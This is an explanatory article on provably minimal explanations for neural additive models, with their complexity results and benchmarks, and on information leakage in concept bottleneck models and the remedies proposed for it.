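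Proving that a set is sufficient means showing that no counterexample exists among possibly infinitely many cases. For a neural network, this requires a verification query, in which a program called a verifier tries to prove that no input in a given region leads to a given output. Leading verifiers compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the score is above the threshold, the proof is finished. If the bounds are too loose to tell, the verifier can split the region and try each part separately. Verification time can grow exponentially with network size, and Refaeli and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers don't yet scale to state-of-the-art networks.

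### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

Suppose a network has 30 inputs and a reviewer wants to know whether five of them are enough to explain a decision. There are 142,506 sets of five, and each may need its own verification query.

Complexity theory describes how much of this work a cleverer method could avoid. NP is the class of yes/no questions where a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Can any change to these 25 inputs flip the decision?" is such a question, because a computer can quickly check a single change that flips it. The reviewer's question has an extra layer, because it asks whether there is a set of five inputs that keeps the decision the same for every setting of the other 25. A proposed set of five isn't quick to check, since a computer still has to rule out a flip across all those settings.

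Questions of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ₂ᵖ). They resemble chess puzzles where you must find a move that wins against every possible reply. Under standard assumptions, the hardest problems at this level can't be solved in polynomial time, even by a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly.

Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient explanation for an ordinary neural network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is believed to be harder than NP-complete. For a linear model with yes/no inputs, it takes polynomial time. Decision trees fall in between. Checking an explanation for a tree is easy, but finding the smallest one is NP-complete, even though people generally consider trees easy to read.

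### Without interactions, sorting is enough

Suppose an additive model approves a loan with a score of 3.2 and would reject it if the score were below 0. Over the allowed range, changing income could lower the score by at most 2.5, and changing debt, age or years in the job could lower it by at most 1 each. If income stays fixed and the other three each lower the score by 1, the score is still 0.2, so income alone is a sufficient explanation for the approval.

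The standard greedy method could easily miss it. That method starts with every input fixed and frees them one at a time, keeping each one free if a verifier confirms that the decision still can't change. If it frees income first, only 0.7 of slack remains, which is too little to free anything else. It ends with an explanation of three inputs, none of which it can drop.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, avoid this by sorting the inputs first. For a NAM without interactions, their algorithm works as follows:

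1. For each input, use the verifier on that input's small network to bound how far its contribution can fall. Ask whether the largest fall is above or below the midpoint of the current bounds, keep the correct half, and repeat.
2. Stop when the bounds for different inputs no longer overlap. The inputs can now be sorted from the smallest possible fall to the largest.
3. Free the inputs in that order until a verification query on the whole model fails. The inputs that are still fixed form a smallest sufficient explanation.

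This works because, if an explanation frees an input that could lower the score more than one it fixes, swapping the two can only raise the lowest possible score. So no explanation of a given size can beat the one that fixes the inputs that could lower the score most. The argument fails when inputs interact, because how far one input can lower the score then depends on which others are free.

Once freeing an input fails in step 3, freeing any later input fails too, so a binary search can find the stopping point. With 30 inputs, this takes about five queries on the whole model. The queries in step 1 can run in parallel on much smaller networks. If two inputs have almost identical falls, separating them can take many rounds, but the total number of queries is at most linear in the size of the model (the number of bits needed to write down its weights).

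On a breast cancer dataset, the algorithm's explanations had 4 inputs on average and took 36 seconds, compared with about 17 inputs and 635 seconds for the greedy method. On the home-equity credit dataset HELOC, they had 5.6 inputs instead of 15.6 but took 318 seconds instead of 146.

Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This produced shorter explanations in five to seven seconds, but only 31% of them on one credit dataset and 25% on HELOC were actually sufficient. A neural network's curve can dip between two samples, so a plot of a NAM, which people usually draw from samples, doesn't prove what the model does. An EBM without pairwise terms doesn't have this problem, because its curves are finite tables and a program can find the lowest entry.

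### With interactions, the hardness returns

Refaeli and colleagues proved that at some fixed interaction order, finding the smallest explanation becomes as hard as for an unrestricted network. Their proof starts from rules of the form "approve if A and B hold, or if B, C and D hold, or …". Each clause has its own component, which outputs 1 if all the clause's conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The model adds these outputs to a constant of −1/2. The score is therefore at least 1/2 if any clause holds and −1/2 if none does, so the model reproduces the rule exactly.

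The order of this model is only the length of its longest clause. But even if every clause is short, finding the fewest conditions that guarantee an approval is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The difficulty comes from the way many small clauses share conditions.

The theorem doesn't specify the order, so it leaves open whether pairwise interactions alone restore the full hardness. They do make it hard to check a single explanation. Suppose a model has yes/no inputs, and some pairs of inputs are linked. Its score is 100 minus the number of linked pairs whose two inputs differ, which makes it an order-2 score. The score can fall below zero only if some division of the inputs into two groups separates more than 100 linked pairs, and deciding whether one exists is the NP-hard problem known as max-cut. A reviewer can therefore learn every term of an order-2 score from a modest number of queries and still have no fast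 general method for finding its lowest value.

### Two ways to make it tractable again

One remedy is to keep interactions from overlapping. A graph can show which inputs interact, with a dot for each input and a line between any two that share a component. Its connected clusters have no inputs in common, so the lowest possible score is the constant plus the sum of each cluster's lowest contribution.

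For each cluster, Refaeli and colleagues' algorithm bounds how far the contribution can fall when any given set of the cluster's inputs is free to vary. A cluster of s inputs has 2ˢ − 1 non-empty sets to check. An optimisation program then chooses the fewest inputs to fix while keeping the total fall within the score's margin. Because the verifier gives only bounds, the algorithm solves an optimistic and a pessimistic version of this problem, tightening the bounds until both versions give explanations of the same size. If the clusters are small, the number of verification queries is again linear in the size of the model, and the result is a smallest explanation in the ordinary sense.

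The other remedy works on models whose interactions do overlap, but it asks for more than ordinary sufficiency. Refaeli and colleagues illustrate it with three yes/no inputs and the score f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃). In the case to be explained, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1. The candidate explanation fixes x₁ and x₃ and leaves x₂ free:

| x₂ | f₁₂(1, x₂) | f₂₃(x₂, 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
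| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1 whether x₂ is 0 or 1, so x₁ and x₃ are sufficient. Strong sufficiency lets each component use its own value of x₂. The first component can use x₂ = 0 while the second uses x₂ = 1, for a total of −2 − 2 = −4, so x₁ and x₃ are not strongly sufficient. No real input has this score, because x₂ can't be 0 and 1 at once.

With private copies, each component's worst case is independent of the others, so the same algorithm applies without merging components into clusters. Every explanation that passes the stronger test is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may be larger than necessary. In the example, x₂ doesn't affect the decision once x₁ and x₃ are fixed, yet every strongly sufficient explanation includes x₂.

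### Results on nine datasets

Refaeli and colleagues tried both methods on nine public datasets. They trained NAMs with a component for every input and every pair for the stronger test, and separate models with small clusters for the sparse method. The table compares both methods with the greedy method, run on the same models with the same verifier. Sizes are the average share of inputs in an explanation, and times are average seconds per case. In each column, the new method comes first and the greedy method second.

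| Dataset | Size, stronger test | Time, stronger test | Size, sparse | Time, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 25.7% / 45.2% | 63 / 2,200 | 19.5% / 25.7% | 867 / 1,070 |
| Bike Sharing | 33.5% / 36.3% | 61 / 1,137 | 23.5% / 29.1% | 243 / 582 |
| Breast Cancer | 4.0% / 3.5% | 127 / 3,082 | 1.6% / 2.4% | 46 / 172 |
| California Housing | 19.7% / 16.7% | 72 / 19 | 15.7% / 16.9% | 50 / 10 |
| COMPAS | 50.6% / 50.3% | 26 / 2,805 | 19.7% / 31.5% | 40 / 1,334 |
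| Diabetes | 10.2% / 11.1% | 38 / 169 | 8.8% / 11.6% | 69 / 79 |
| German Credit | 64.9% / 77.7% | 137 / 3,550 | 31.3% / 66.3% | 216 / 3,064 |
| Heart Disease | 29.1% / 27.1% | 131 / 2,766 | 18.9% / 24.5% | 183 / 921 |
| HELOC | 38.4% / 72.0% | 910 / 3,596 | 21.1% / 55.2% | 710 / 2,991 |

The largest practical gain is in the sparse setting on HELOC, where the new method's explanations cover about 5 of the 22 inputs, compared with about 12 for the greedy method. California Housing is the exception on running time because it has only eight inputs, so the greedy method needs few queries.

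The greedy method is a weak baseline for explanation size because it often reached its limit of about an hour per case, so some of its long explanations probably come from unfinished searches. On Adult, a better general-purpose method called VeriX+ found explanations about as small as those from the stronger test (25.5% of inputs) in the cases it solved. VeriX+ took a median of 332 seconds and solved 7,562 of 9,769 cases, while the new method took 18 seconds and solved 9,665. The clearest benefit of using the additive structure is therefore speed. None of these experiments includes an unrestricted network, so they don't directly measure how much easier proofs become when a developer restricts the model.

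The explanations are short partly because the inputs may change only slightly. On Diabetes, an exhaustive search found that the smallest explanation had 0.62 inputs on average, so many decisions needed no fixed inputs. Such small changes couldn't flip them. Explanations under the stronger test averaged 0.82 inputs. When Refaeli and colleagues let numerical inputs on Heart Disease take any value in the range of the training data, the average explanation under the stronger test grew from 29% of the inputs to 61%.

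For one patient whom the model classified as free of heart disease, the stronger test gave an explanation with five inputs, including the type of chest pain and whether exercise caused angina. A greedy search that started with the least sensitive inputs gave an explanation with eight. The five-input result doesn't prove the paper's further claim that no explanation with four or fewer inputs exists, because a smaller set could be sufficient in the ordinary sense and still fail the stronger test.

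Even pairwise interactions made proofs much slower. On the Heart Disease dataset, proofs took about one second per case for a NAM without interactions, 131 seconds for the full pairwise model, and 183 seconds for the sparse one. All three models were equally accurate.

Explanations took even longer at higher orders. On Bike Sharing, the sparse method averaged 243 seconds per case at order 2 and 914 at order 3. At order 4, it produced a usable explanation for only 32% of cases within an hour. But the largest cluster also grew, from four inputs to five and then six, so the results don't show how much of the slowdown came from order and how much from overlap.

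### Questions that stay hard without interactions

Besides proving that an explanation is sufficient, a reviewer might want to answer other questions about a model. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) worked out how hard several of these questions are for models without any interactions, and found that additivity often doesn't make them easier.

For a model with continuous inputs and neural components, checking a given explanation is as hard in the worst case as it is for an unrestricted network. So is finding the fewest inputs whose change would flip a decision. Even with only one input, a deep network can represent a curve with exponentially many bends, so the curve's lowest point can be hard to find. Splines, the smooth piecewise curves of classical GAMs, don't have this problem because a formula gives the lowest point of each piece.

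If each input has only a short list of possible values, a program can answer both questions in polynomial time by trying every value, whatever the components are. Developers can therefore make proofs easier by dividing continuous inputs into ranges. EBM software already does this, so the paper's hardness results for EBMs with continuous inputs should matter little in practice.

It can be hard to determine whether an input ever affects a decision, even in an additive model. Suppose an applicant's sex adds 1 point to a score and the model approves loans at 1,000 points. Sex changes a decision only if some combination of the other inputs adds up to exactly 999. Checking whether numbers from a list can add up to an exact total is a well-known hard problem when the numbers have many digits. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz proved that the general question is coNP-complete even for additive models whose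 inputs have short lists of possible values. A flat curve for sex would immediately show that it never affects a decision, so the difficulty arises when an input has a small effect on the score that may never change a decision.

Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates, are easy to compute for an additive model's numerical output if the average of each curve is easy to compute. With independent inputs, each input's Shapley value is its contribution minus its average contribution. When the output is a yes/no decision, computing Shapley values is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz suggest rounding the model's coefficients. If each input has only a few possible values, this limits the number of possible totals enough for a program to keep track of them.

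The computation needed to find Shapley values for a numerical score depends largely on interaction order. *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) shows that when the model's decomposition is known, this computation depends on the decomposition's order and number of components, and does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Designing a model for proof

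For smallest explanations, the way interactions overlap can matter more than their order. Take three models with 12 inputs each:

| Components | Order | Largest cluster | Sets of free inputs to bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate pairs | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Four separate triples | 3 | 3 | 28 |
| A chain of 11 overlapping pairs | 2 | 12 | 4,095 |

The model with triples has a higher order than the chain but far fewer sets to bound. But cluster size is an inexact measure of difficulty, because with yes/no inputs, a program can quickly check an explanation of the chain by working along it one input at a time.

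Developers who choose pairs only for accuracy are likely to end up with large clusters. If an EBM with 13 inputs uses all 65 pairs that InterpretML allows by default, at least 12 of the inputs must be in the same cluster. A developer who wants explanations that are provably the smallest would have to choose pairs that overlap less.

Worst-case hardness doesn't tell us how hard typical cases are. On California Housing, an exhaustive search solved all 4,128 test cases with a median time of 6.5 seconds, because eight inputs have only 256 subsets. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) avoids the hardness results by weakening the requirements. Its algorithm only has to succeed on most cases, and its explanations may fail for a small share of the settings of the other inputs. That may be good enough for explaining routine decisions, but an auditor looking for a rare failure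 may care most about the exceptions.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a computer can efficiently learn a class of models from examples, a defender can also efficiently recognise inputs that trigger a fault planted in a model from that class, provided the attacker can't choose the trigger.

Limiting overlap reduced accuracy very little in Refaeli and colleagues' experiments. Their sparse models were at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the full pairwise models, and slightly more accurate on three of the nine datasets. They also tested whether small clusters arise without a developer imposing them. On two medical datasets, they trained an ordinary network, detected its strongest interactions, and fitted an additive model with only those. No cluster had more than four inputs, and the algorithm found a smallest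 explanation for every test case. The additive models were less accurate than the original networks by 2.6 points on Diabetes and 3.3 on Heart Disease, but the test sets were small, so these gaps amount to four patients on Diabetes and two on Heart Disease.

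## Do concept bottlenecks restrict what a model can use?

A 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 150,528 inputs (three colour values per pixel), and no single input means enough for the curves and proofs described so far to be useful. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) makes its prediction from named concepts instead. This design can limit how the concepts combine, but it places few limits on what information the model uses from the pixels.

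### Two stages and two losses

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned standard image networks into CBMs for two tasks. The first was grading arthritis in knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was identifying bird species, using 112 yes/no concepts about features such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird photographs came from CUB, a set of 11,788 pictures of 200 species that has become the standard test for CBMs.

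A CBM has two parts. The concept encoder g, usually a large image network, turns an image x into one score per concept. The predictor f, usually much smaller, turns those scores into the output, so the whole model is f(g(x)). Training uses two losses. The concept loss penalises differences between the scores and concept labels supplied by people, and the task loss penalises wrong outputs. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to use them:

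- **Independent:** Train the encoder on the concept loss, and separately train the predictor on the true concept labels. The predictor receives the encoder's scores only once the model is in use.
- **Sequential:** Train the encoder on the concept loss, freeze it, and then train the predictor on the encoder's scores.
- **Joint:** Train both parts at once on the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match the concepts at all.

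A person can correct the model while it is running. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can overwrite that one score and run the predictor again. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the dataset's labels. On the x-rays, graded from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Correcting a yes/no concept is more awkward because sequential and joint predictors take in unbounded scores, so no score means a definite "yes". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no".

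Checking 112 concepts per image also takes a lot of work. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) orders the concepts so that a person can check the most informative ones first and stop when the prediction is right. Its main result is that the expected number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts. With a list that doubles at each level, this holds only if the chance of having to continue at least halves each time. The paper's fitted rate on CUB was 0.96, which is far too slow a decline if it applies to each level. The person must also be able to tell when the prediction is right.

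The 2020 results were encouraging, particularly on the x-rays:

| Model | X-ray grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the x-rays, probably because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) explains that one weakness of independent training is that the predictor learns from true labels but then has to use the encoder's imperfect scores.

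### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons still show a gap on labelled concepts. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary network with a CBM and a "hard" CBM, which rounds every concept score to yes or no before passing it to the predictor.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | CBM | Hard CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (200 bird species) | 82.5% | 75.2% | 70.8% |
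| AwA2 (50 kinds of animal) | 95.3% | 92.3% | 90.1% |
| PBC (5 types of white blood cell) | 99.7% | 98.8% | 95.9% |

To avoid the cost of human labels, many newer CBMs use a language model to propose the concepts and a vision-language model to label the images by scoring how well each concept's text matches each image. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compared such CBMs with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the features of the same image network. On ImageNet100, which has 100 kinds of object, the CBM was right 82.3% of the time and the probe 91.3%. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the CBM was right 33.6% of the time and the probe 47.3%. Training the CBM to imitate the probe raised its accuracy to 85.5% on ImageNet100 and 35.4% on Places365.

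The gap almost disappears with a strong enough image network. In the best combination that Tapli and colleagues tried on ImageNet100, the CBM reached 96.1% and the probe 96.6%. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a CBM that matched the unrestricted model it learned from on four of six datasets and came within two points on the other two. However, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concepts Worth Having* that CBMs with automatic labels predict the task about as well as other CBMs but learn less accurate concepts.

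A small performance gap between models with and without a concept bottleneck is hard to interpret. The concepts may contain everything the task needs, or their scores may carry information unrelated to their names.

### Where the interactions go

For the birds, Koh and colleagues used a linear predictor. The score for a species s is

bₛ + wₛ₁g₁(x) + wₛ₂g₂(x) + … + wₛ,₁₁₂g₁₁₂(x)

where each gⱼ(x) is the score of one concept and each w is a fixed weight. The concepts do not interact in this score. A reviewer can read the 112 weights for a species and see exactly how much "red wing" adds, whatever the beak looks like.

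But each gⱼ is a deep network that can combine any number of pixels, so the species score can have as high an interaction order in the pixels as an ordinary network's score. The last layer differs from an ordinary network's only in that the concept loss has trained each feature to agree with a label. Methods for proving properties of additive models could therefore show that certain concept scores guarantee a species, but not which photographs produce those scores.

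The predictor doesn't have to be additive either. For the x-rays, Koh and colleagues used a three-layer network, in which all ten concepts could interact. A linear predictor was about as accurate before they corrected any concepts, but it improved less afterward, and they could not explain why.

Concept labels discourage some shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in one type of place during training, then shuffled the places for the test. The ordinary network's error was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint CBM. Several species share each concept, so a background that identifies one species predicts the concept poorly. This result is evidence about one shortcut and does not establish a limit on what the encoder can use.

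In some CBMs, the concept names place almost no limit on what the model can use. Suppose a frozen image network supplies two features, h₁ and h₂, and the encoder computes the "concepts" c₁ = h₁ + h₂ and c₂ = h₁ − h₂. A linear predictor can recover both features, since h₁ = (c₁ + c₂)/2 and h₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/2. It can therefore do anything a linear probe on h₁ and h₂ could do, whatever c₁ and c₂ are called.

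Tapli and colleagues found this problem in several influential designs where both stages are linear. Such a model still reached over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 when the concept names were random strings of letters, and did as well when they were terms from Roman law. After a non-linear step was added to the encoder, meaningless names reduced accuracy by roughly 25 points. Accuracy was still about 60% on 100 classes, so the non-linear step did not ensure that the scores contain only the information their names describe.

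### A "sports" score that also carries gender

Leakage is information that a concept variable carries beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose a CBM reads job applications and has a single concept, "plays a sport". In the past, the employer invited only men who played a sport. Half of the applicants are men, and half of each sex play a sport. The model invites anyone whose sports score is above 0.8.

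| Applicant | Sports score | Decision | Score after correction | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, plays | 0.9 | Invite | 0.9 | Invite |
| Woman, plays | 0.7 | Reject | 0.9 | Invite |
| Man, doesn't play | 0.3 | Reject | 0.1 | Reject |
| Woman, doesn't play | 0.1 | Reject | 0.1 | Reject |

The score is above 0.5 for exactly the applicants who play a sport, so the concept accuracy is 100%. But small differences in the score also reveal the applicant's gender. The rule "plays a sport and is a man" is an interaction between two facts, and the model applies it with a threshold on one variable.

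A reviewer who inspects the model finds one concept, no mention of gender, and no interactions. The reviewer may interpret the score of 0.7 as a 70% chance that the woman plays a sport. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage rules out this interpretation.

Correction also fails. If the reviewer confirms that the woman plays a sport by entering 0.9, the standard value for "yes", the decision changes even though the model had predicted the concept correctly. Once the reviewer has done this for everyone, the model's agreement with past decisions falls from 100% to 75%. The lost accuracy here came from reproducing discrimination, which nobody should want to keep, but the reviewer never learns that her corrections removed it. In a medical model, the same effect could discard a useful sign of disease.

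The example also shows two ways to measure leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as accuracy above the best possible with the true concepts. The best possible accuracy from knowing only whether an applicant plays a sport is 75%, and the model's accuracy is 100%, so the leakage is 25 points. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) compares how much information the score and the true concept contain about the outcome. The score contains 0.81 bits and the true concept 0.31.

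Real models show similar behaviour. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and used it to predict that a person was male. Such leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so ordinary tests can miss it.

Concept scores can also leak extra information without joint training. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model predicts whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". The true concepts determine the answer for those two digits but don't help with the other eight, half of which are even, so the best possible accuracy from them is 60% if all digits are equally common. But some of those eight look more like a 3 than others do, so their scores differ, and a predictor trained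 on the scores can use the differences.

Joint training directly rewards the encoder for putting useful extra information into the scores. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that joint models encoded information about the target beyond what the concepts contain, while independent and sequential training gave the encoder no incentive to do so. Koh and colleagues had already seen a sign of this on the x-rays, where the error of a joint model with a very small λ rose slightly when its scores were replaced with the true concepts.

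Rounding scores to yes or no would remove the gender information from the sports example. Rounding protects much less when there are many concepts, because eight yes/no values can give each of 200 species its own code.

### What the bird concepts contain

Koh and colleagues cleaned up CUB's noisy concept labels by majority vote. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every photograph of a crow received it, even if the wings were out of view. A network that recognises the species can therefore predict all 112 concept labels correctly without detecting any of the concepts in the photograph.

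*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares these species-wide labels with the original annotations for each photograph. The two agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. CBMs reach about 95% concept accuracy on the species-wide labels, which would be impossible for an encoder that predicted only what each photograph shows.

They then trained classifiers on the original annotations alone, without the photographs. The best one identified 37.5% of species, compared with over 70% for common CBMs. The annotations are noisy because only one person labelled each photograph, so 37.5% is a rough reference, not an upper limit. But the difference is large enough to suggest that much of CBMs' accuracy on CUB doesn't come from the labelled concepts.

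To find its source, they restricted the encoder itself. They computed each concept score from one small square of the image at a time and kept the highest value. Then they froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the concept scores.

| What the encoder can see at once | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
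| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

This restricts interactions among distant pixels, and it removed most of the surplus. The 1,089 pixels in a 33-by-33 square can still interact freely, so the useful restriction was on which inputs could combine, as in the proofs about additive models. Changing the encoder may have had other effects too, and Saralajew and colleagues don't treat the drop as an exact measure of the role of distant pixels. When they added joint training to the 33-pixel version, species accuracy from the scores rose to 55% and concept accuracy fell to 70.6%.

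Even small squares didn't guarantee that a score came from the right part of the bird. With species-wide labels, the square with the highest score was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head identifies a species well, so the encoder used it as a stand-in for the body, wings and tail. Training on the original annotations changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. A person who corrects "striped belly" after looking at the belly may therefore be overwriting a score that the predictor uses as evidence about the head.

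### Penalising everything except the concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a score for containing all the information about its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, one score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss.

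The minimal CBM adds a third loss, based on the information bottleneck, which penalises any information in a score that the concept's true label doesn't account for. For a yes/no concept, the loss pulls the score towards +3 if the label is "yes" and −3 if it is "no". The encoder also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which hides small differences between scores. If training had pulled players' sports scores to 3.1 for men and 2.9 for women, a predictor given the noisy scores could predict a player's gender correctly only 54% of the time.

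To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known attributes out of the concept list and calculated how much the concept scores reduced uncertainty about those attributes, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. A score of 0% means no measured leakage, and 100% means the concept scores reveal the attributes completely. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain simple objects in controlled scenes, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object.

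| Dataset | Leakage, CBM | Leakage, strict minimal CBM | Task accuracy, CBM | Task accuracy, strict minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the concepts are nearly useless for the task of naming the object's shape. The ordinary CBM still had almost perfect task accuracy, so nearly all of that accuracy came from leakage. The strict penalty removed the leakage, and task accuracy fell to what the concepts could support. Concept accuracy hardly changed on any dataset.

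The penalty was much less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strict version lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and removed almost none of the measured leakage. A low leakage figure can also be misleading. With a milder penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage was only 2.5%, yet the model still named every shape correctly. The test measured leakage of floor and wall colours but not of shape, so the encoder was probably passing on the shape. An auditor who tests for a few kinds of hidden information therefore can't rule out others.

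The penalty made corrections more reliable. In ordinary CBMs, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error. Minimal CBMs with a mild or medium penalty improved the most from corrections. On AwA2, where every model leaked little, corrections worked about equally well for all.

### Buying accuracy back

Developers can also accept that the concepts are incomplete and give the predictor more information. A concept embedding model (CEM) replaces each concept's single number with a vector. The encoder uses the image to compute two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and the model mixes them according to the concept's visible score. If each vector has 16 numbers and there are 112 concepts, the predictor receives 1,792 numbers, but a reviewer sees only the 112 scores.

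In He and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy on CUB from 75.2% to 79.9%, closing almost two thirds of the gap to an ordinary network, but raised it by only 0.1 points on AwA2. But the visible scores no longer account for the predictions. Saralajew and colleagues found that a CEM identified CUB species with 76.9% accuracy, while a linear classifier trained on its visible scores reached only 69.7%. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%.

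They also blurred the part of the bird that each concept refers to. The CEM's score for that concept fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. A reviewer watching the scores would have seen little sign of a change. The reviewer also can't fully correct a concept, because setting it to "present" selects a vector that still depends on the rest of the image.

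A hybrid CBM keeps single-number concepts and adds a side channel of unlabelled features. If the predictor is linear, a reviewer can still read what each concept adds, but the side channel may repeat the same information. Suppose a bone spur adds 2 points to a severity score through its concept and 3 through the side channel. If the model detects a spur that isn't there, correcting the concept removes only 2 of the 5 points. Koh and colleagues warned of this problem in 2020. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), describes one response, a concept layer for language models with training meant to remove concept information from the side channel.

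A developer at least knows where a side channel is and could limit its effect. If the developer caps the channel's total contribution to a linear predictor's score at 1 point in either direction, the channel can't change any yes/no decision where the concepts alone put the score more than 1 point from the threshold. A CEM's hidden information is inside the concept vectors, so it has no separate contribution to cap.

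Both designs can also work poorly on unfamiliar images. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) found that such images pushed the internal representations of CEMs and hybrid CBMs outside the range seen in training. Its alternative, MixCEM, kept them within that range, which made corrections much more effective.

Saralajew and colleagues accept leakage when the concept list is incomplete, because the model may need the extra information to predict well. They ask only that developers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. But for a reviewer checking whether a model uses gender, leakage is a problem even when it improves accuracy.

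### Bottlenecks made of words

Another response to leakage is to pass the predictor ordinary text. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), a frozen multimodal model writes several descriptions of each image, and a program deletes the names of classes and broader groups from them. A separate language model then predicts the class from each description, and the system averages the scores. The classifier never receives the pixels, and the captioning model is not trained on the task, so it is not rewarded for hiding useful signals in its wording.

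With captions, accuracy was 76.9% on CUB and 73.9% on ImageNet, compared with 86.7% and 81.6% for Tapli and colleagues' best CBMs. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, accuracy was 84.2% with captions and 99.2% with a hybrid CBM. On food photographs, captions were slightly more accurate than the hybrid (93.7% against 92.6%). These systems use different image networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate how using text affects accuracy.

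Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free by construction, but this is true only in a narrow sense. A captioning model that recognises a crow may write "black wings" even when the wings are hidden, just as species-wide labels list black wings for every crow. Deleting the word "crow" from the caption doesn't remove this information about the species.

The text also moves the interactions into the classifier, a transformer that can combine words in any way, as BERT did with "never" and "fails". To explain a prediction, Cagliyan and colleagues delete phrases and measure how far the score falls. This is a post-hoc explanation, so the predictor is no longer readable, although its input is.

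Editing the text changes predictions. For the 20 most frequently misclassified bird species, adding one phrase to each description raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5%. But the phrase was the one most strongly associated with the correct species, and the experiment included no check that it was true of the photograph. The gain is therefore limited evidence of how much an accurate correction would help.

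Chat-CBM, built by He and colleagues, keeps a conventional concept encoder. For datasets with labelled concepts, it converts every concept score above 0.5 into words and gives the list to a large language model, which chooses a class. A user can correct the list in conversation, or add a concept the encoder doesn't score. In one example, the system misclassified a crested auklet as a rhinoceros auklet, then changed its answer after a user mentioned a forward-arching feather on the bird's head.

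Chat-CBM was 81.5% accurate on CUB, close to the ordinary network's 82.5%, and 96.4% accurate on AwA2, slightly above the ordinary network. Some of this accuracy comes from information outside the listed concepts. The language model also received written descriptions of the candidate species, which raised a smaller version's accuracy on CUB from 64.5% to 77.1%. On CUB, the language model typically chose between only two candidates, which the ordinary CBM's predictor selected from its numerical scores. Leaked information can still influence that selection, although He and colleagues train the encoder and predictor independently to reduce the risk.

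Without labelled concepts, the system did worse. On ImageNet it reached 66.7% with two examples per class, while a conventional CBM trained on all the data reached 84.1%. Running a large language model for every image also takes extra compute.

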